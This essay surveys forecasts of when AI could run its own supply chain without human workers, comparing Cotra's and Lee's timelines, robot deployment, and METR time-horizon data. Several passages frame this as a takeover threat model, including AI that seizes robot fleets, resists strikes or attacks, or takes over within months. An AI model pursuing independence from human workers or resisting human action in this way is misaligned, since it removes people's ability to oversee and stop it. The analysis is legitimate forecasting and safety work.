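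Saving wages is a much weaker motive. If the 200 permanent workers on a 500-megawatt campus each cost $100,000 a year, they would cost $20 million a year in total, while the chips they look after cost billions. An owner would gain little by replacing them with robots unless the robots were faster or more careful, or the owner couldn't find enough people. The high value of the equipment also makes owners cautious, because a robot that pulls the wrong cable could interrupt a job on thousands of GPUs. I would be surprised if most owners left robots unsupervised before the robots had a long record of success.

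### The same machines under a better AI

A more capable AI could remove only some of the reasons today's robots fail. Meta's inventory robots, for example, struggle with corners and cables, a problem that better software might solve in a day. Their cameras can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, but an AI could get much of the same information from the servers over the network. The robots also spend a lot of time charging, and workers sometimes have to move them between buildings. Fixing those problems would take more batteries, more robots or different doors.

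The commercial record can also make robots look less useful than they would be to an AI that had lost its workers. Meta has little reason to rely on a robot that takes three times as long as a technician, but an AI with no technicians could use three such robots, as long as they didn't break more than they fixed. But all these robots have people nearby who charge them, rescue them and do the tasks they can't, and nobody has run a data centre or a mine for a year without those people.

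Waymo's experience gives some support to Cotra's view that robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware. A person could always have driven its cars safely, but they became useful as driverless taxis when the software was good enough. If humanoid robots are similar, a better AI could put many of the tens of thousands already shipped to work by updating their software. Most robots now in use are more limited by their hardware. An AI that took over Amazon's whole fleet would control a million robots, but most of them could do little more than carry shelves across a flat floor.

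## Forecasts of when AI could do without people

Cotra and Lee know about much the same robots and trials, but their forecasts for self-sufficient AI are about 40 years apart. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that it might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably keep going for centuries. In a debate with Cotra, Lee said 20 years was the earliest that sounded plausible to him. He gave it a less than 10% chance of happening by then and a 10–20% chance of never happening, with a median of 50 years.

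Ten years without self-sufficient AI would not settle which forecast is better. Lee puts the chance of that outcome at 90% or more, and Cotra puts it at 50% or less. Someone who starts out thinking the two forecasts are equally likely to be the better one should, after those ten years, still give Cotra's roughly a one-in-three chance.

### Why they disagree

Cotra recalled a tweet in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but that it would have too few robots to use them. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026), she suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk hold a similar view. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Now even some sceptics expect it within a few years, and people argue about how soon it would change the physical world.

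Lee thinks that once someone has a working humanoid with everything one would expect of a human body, it would take 10 to 20 years to build the factories and produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. Very roughly, that leaves 30 to 40 of his 50 years for inventing the prototype. He accepts that costs fall predictably once a product is in mass production. Cotra suspects that today's robot bodies are closer to good enough than Lee thinks and mainly lack a good mind. If so, better AI could allow mass production to start soon.

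She also assumes in her ten-year forecast that AI will become much better at learning unfamiliar work, including the tacit knowledge it requires, which Lee thinks AI might lack.

They also disagree about how fast companies would adopt machines that worked. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry has few consumer rules to follow, likes new technology and is already automating its own research. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could buy it or do the work itself. This argument is convincing for chip designers and data centres, but less so for the outer parts of the AI production stack, because an AI company would struggle to buy a national grid or Chile's state-owned copper mines.

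Lee expects most owners to choose a cheap specialised robot working with a person over a humanoid. The robot might be bolted to the floor, and the person would bring it boxes of parts and repair it when it broke. That arrangement could be so profitable that owners would have little reason to automate the person's work.

Cotra's forecast also includes some chance that AI would use microscopic self-copying machines instead of robots, so setbacks with robot hands would lower her estimate by only a limited amount. Lee thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

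### What would change their minds

Collier asked both of them what they would look for in the next two or three years. Cotra would like graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories make. She also wonders whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which mass production could reduce. If not, engineers still need to invent something. She would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated completely, or if machines were not taking over more of the work in chip factories and power production.

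Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. If their numbers rose rapidly, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. If robotics advanced rapidly but manufacturers made few humanoids, he would expect people to remain essential. Cotra puts less weight on humanoids because specialised machines could also reduce the number of people AI needs, though she allows that the last jobs might require something more humanlike.

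Humanoid shipments have already grown in the way Lee described, from 16,000 in 2025 to more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. He chose this test because cheap, reliable robots could do most jobs even with poor hands, but many of the robots shipped so far entertain people or collect training data, and sales figures don't measure how often they break. The growth should change Lee's view a little, though much less than evidence that thousands of humanoids had worked for a year with few repairs.

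Robotics has passed Cotra's stagnation test, though the test was easy. Figure's robots improved from completing 8% of chores in unfamiliar homes to 56% when their model could learn from recordings of people. Counting the people who keep AI running would be a harder test of her forecast, but nobody has yet mapped the stack in the way she wants.

### Dates for Cotra's six milestones

Cotra gave a more detailed forecast in April 2026 in *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), which applies her thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production. She expected AIs to reach research adequacy within a couple of years and wrote that she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they already had. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by the AI safety organisation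 Redwood Research, gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | by about 2028 | no later than mid-2032 |
| Parity | early 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | about 2031 | no earlier than mid-2032 |

The limits for production adequacy and supremacy follow from the definitions, since adequacy can't come after parity and supremacy can't come before it.

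The median forecast of mid-2032 for parity in production is a stronger claim than it looks. Redwood Research defines parity as the point when firing everyone in a field would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. People ran the entire chip industry with the AI of 2020, so machines that had reached parity could produce more without people than that industry could, and would very probably be self-sufficient. The forecast is about four years earlier than the "10-year 50% forecast" that Cotra mentioned in her debate with Lee.

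Redwood Research expects research parity in early 2031. Its median forecast for production parity is late 2034, but this also requires AI to reach parity at winning wars, including strategy and logistics. A strike would pose little threat to an AI that had passed this milestone, and the AI might also be able to resist an attack. The forecast accounts for ordinary regulation but mostly excludes aggressive government action to slow AI.

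Cotra's two parity dates are two and a half years apart, but she probably expects a shorter wait between them, because the gap between two median dates can be longer than the median wait. If a project has two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, the median for each stage is one year. But both stages take one year only 36% of the time, so the median for the whole project is 11 years. Subtracting the first stage's median from the project's would wrongly suggest that the second stage usually takes ten years. Redwood Research's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at remote work are about three and a half years apart, but its median for the wait between them is about 1.75 years.

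### METR's measurements of AI research

Evidence since April suggests that AI may reach the research milestones sooner than Cotra forecast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, around September 2028.

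METR's time horizons are uncertain, but this has little effect on forecasts based on their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people take on tasks. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, an error of 2.3 times would move the date when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours by about four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

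AI's progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model to write code by running the code, but they may need months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

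Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds that time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. He also finds that the gap is growing, so real-world use could lag METR's trend by longer than that.

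AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR found that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

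Cotra argues that for AI progress to double in speed, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Part of AI progress comes from extra computing power, which AI has not sped up. If computing power and better algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If it matters as much as their labour, their output grows with the square root of their labour, so tripling their output takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates the required increase today at ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times.

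Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier because of METR's assessment. They forecast when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all office work before 2028. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's figures. The new forecasts therefore depend heavily on evidence that the public can't see.

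None of these research milestones requires a robot. If AI automated research in 2027 instead of 2030, it would have fewer robots to direct. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million four to six years after full automation becomes possible. That would be between late 2031 and late 2033, close to Cotra's date for production parity, but only if robots could do every job by the end of 2027. Faster research might therefore speed up the arrival of superintelligence more than that of self-sufficiency.

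*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. If they took over that soon, people would still be doing nearly all the physical work.

### Other forecasts

Some researchers who follow the same evidence expect slower change. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median is later than Cotra's date and decades earlier than Lee's. If full automation means every job, he might expect self-sufficient AI somewhat sooner, since machines could maintain themselves without learning to cut hair or look after children.

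Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates, though the answers depend greatly on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, even though the two dates should be close because occupations are made of tasks.

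The forecast date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the team's survey a year before, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. The survey is good evidence that many researchers doubted machines would soon do all physical work, but the 69-year difference suggests that few had a settled view of when that would happen.

Forecasts about particular numbers of robots are easier to check. Denain and Rivière accompanied their study of robot production with a series of questions on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions and scores them once the answers are known. Questions that can be answered within a few years could show who is good at forecasting robotics long before anyone can test Lee's median.

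### Two track records

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had been too cautious. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, did worst along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to score 32% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of the year, and it had reached 94% by September.

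Cotra also thought she had underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In March METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative. But METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, so she may have been too quick to criticise her forecast. The comparison is loose because the new tasks are harder.

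Predictions about self-driving cars have often been wrong in the other direction, by being too optimistic about timing. In 2016 Ford promised a fleet of cars without steering wheels by 2021, and in 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Musk also hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus humanoid robots in 2025, but Tesla shipped a few hundred at most that year. Lee (2026) mentions in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that he won a 2010 bet about the future of autonomous vehicles, but one bet is little evidence about humanoids.

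Some of the difference between the two records comes from who made the predictions. The famous failed predictions about cars and robots came largely from companies selling them. Todd found that AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, while outsiders expected far too little. Outsiders have recently underestimated robots as well, as Morgan Stanley did with Chinese sales of humanoids in 2026. Comparing independent forecasts of software with independent forecasts of robots would be fairer and would probably show a smaller difference.

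The required reliability also differs. A time horizon counts a task as achievable if the model succeeds half the time. That success rate can be useful in mathematics, because a computer can check the proofs and discard the bad ones, but a taxi that completed only half its journeys safely would be worthless. Many power station repairs are more like driving than mathematics, because a failed attempt may damage the equipment.

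Software also spreads without new machines at each customer's site. AI companies could double their revenue by selling access over the internet to people who already had computers. They needed more data centres, but one data centre can serve millions of customers. A robot can repair only one pump at a time, and somebody has to build, deliver and maintain each robot. These limits on how fast robots spread should still apply after AI becomes much more intelligent.

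The record on software is therefore a good reason to expect AI to automate research early, but production may take longer given the record on robots. This makes a long wait between superintelligence and self-sufficiency more likely. If Lifland and colleagues were right about office work and Lee's median were also right, a superintelligence might need human workers for nearly half a century. It is hard to believe that both are right, because the superintelligence would have those decades to work on better robots, and Lee thinks that enough smart AI would probably find a solution.
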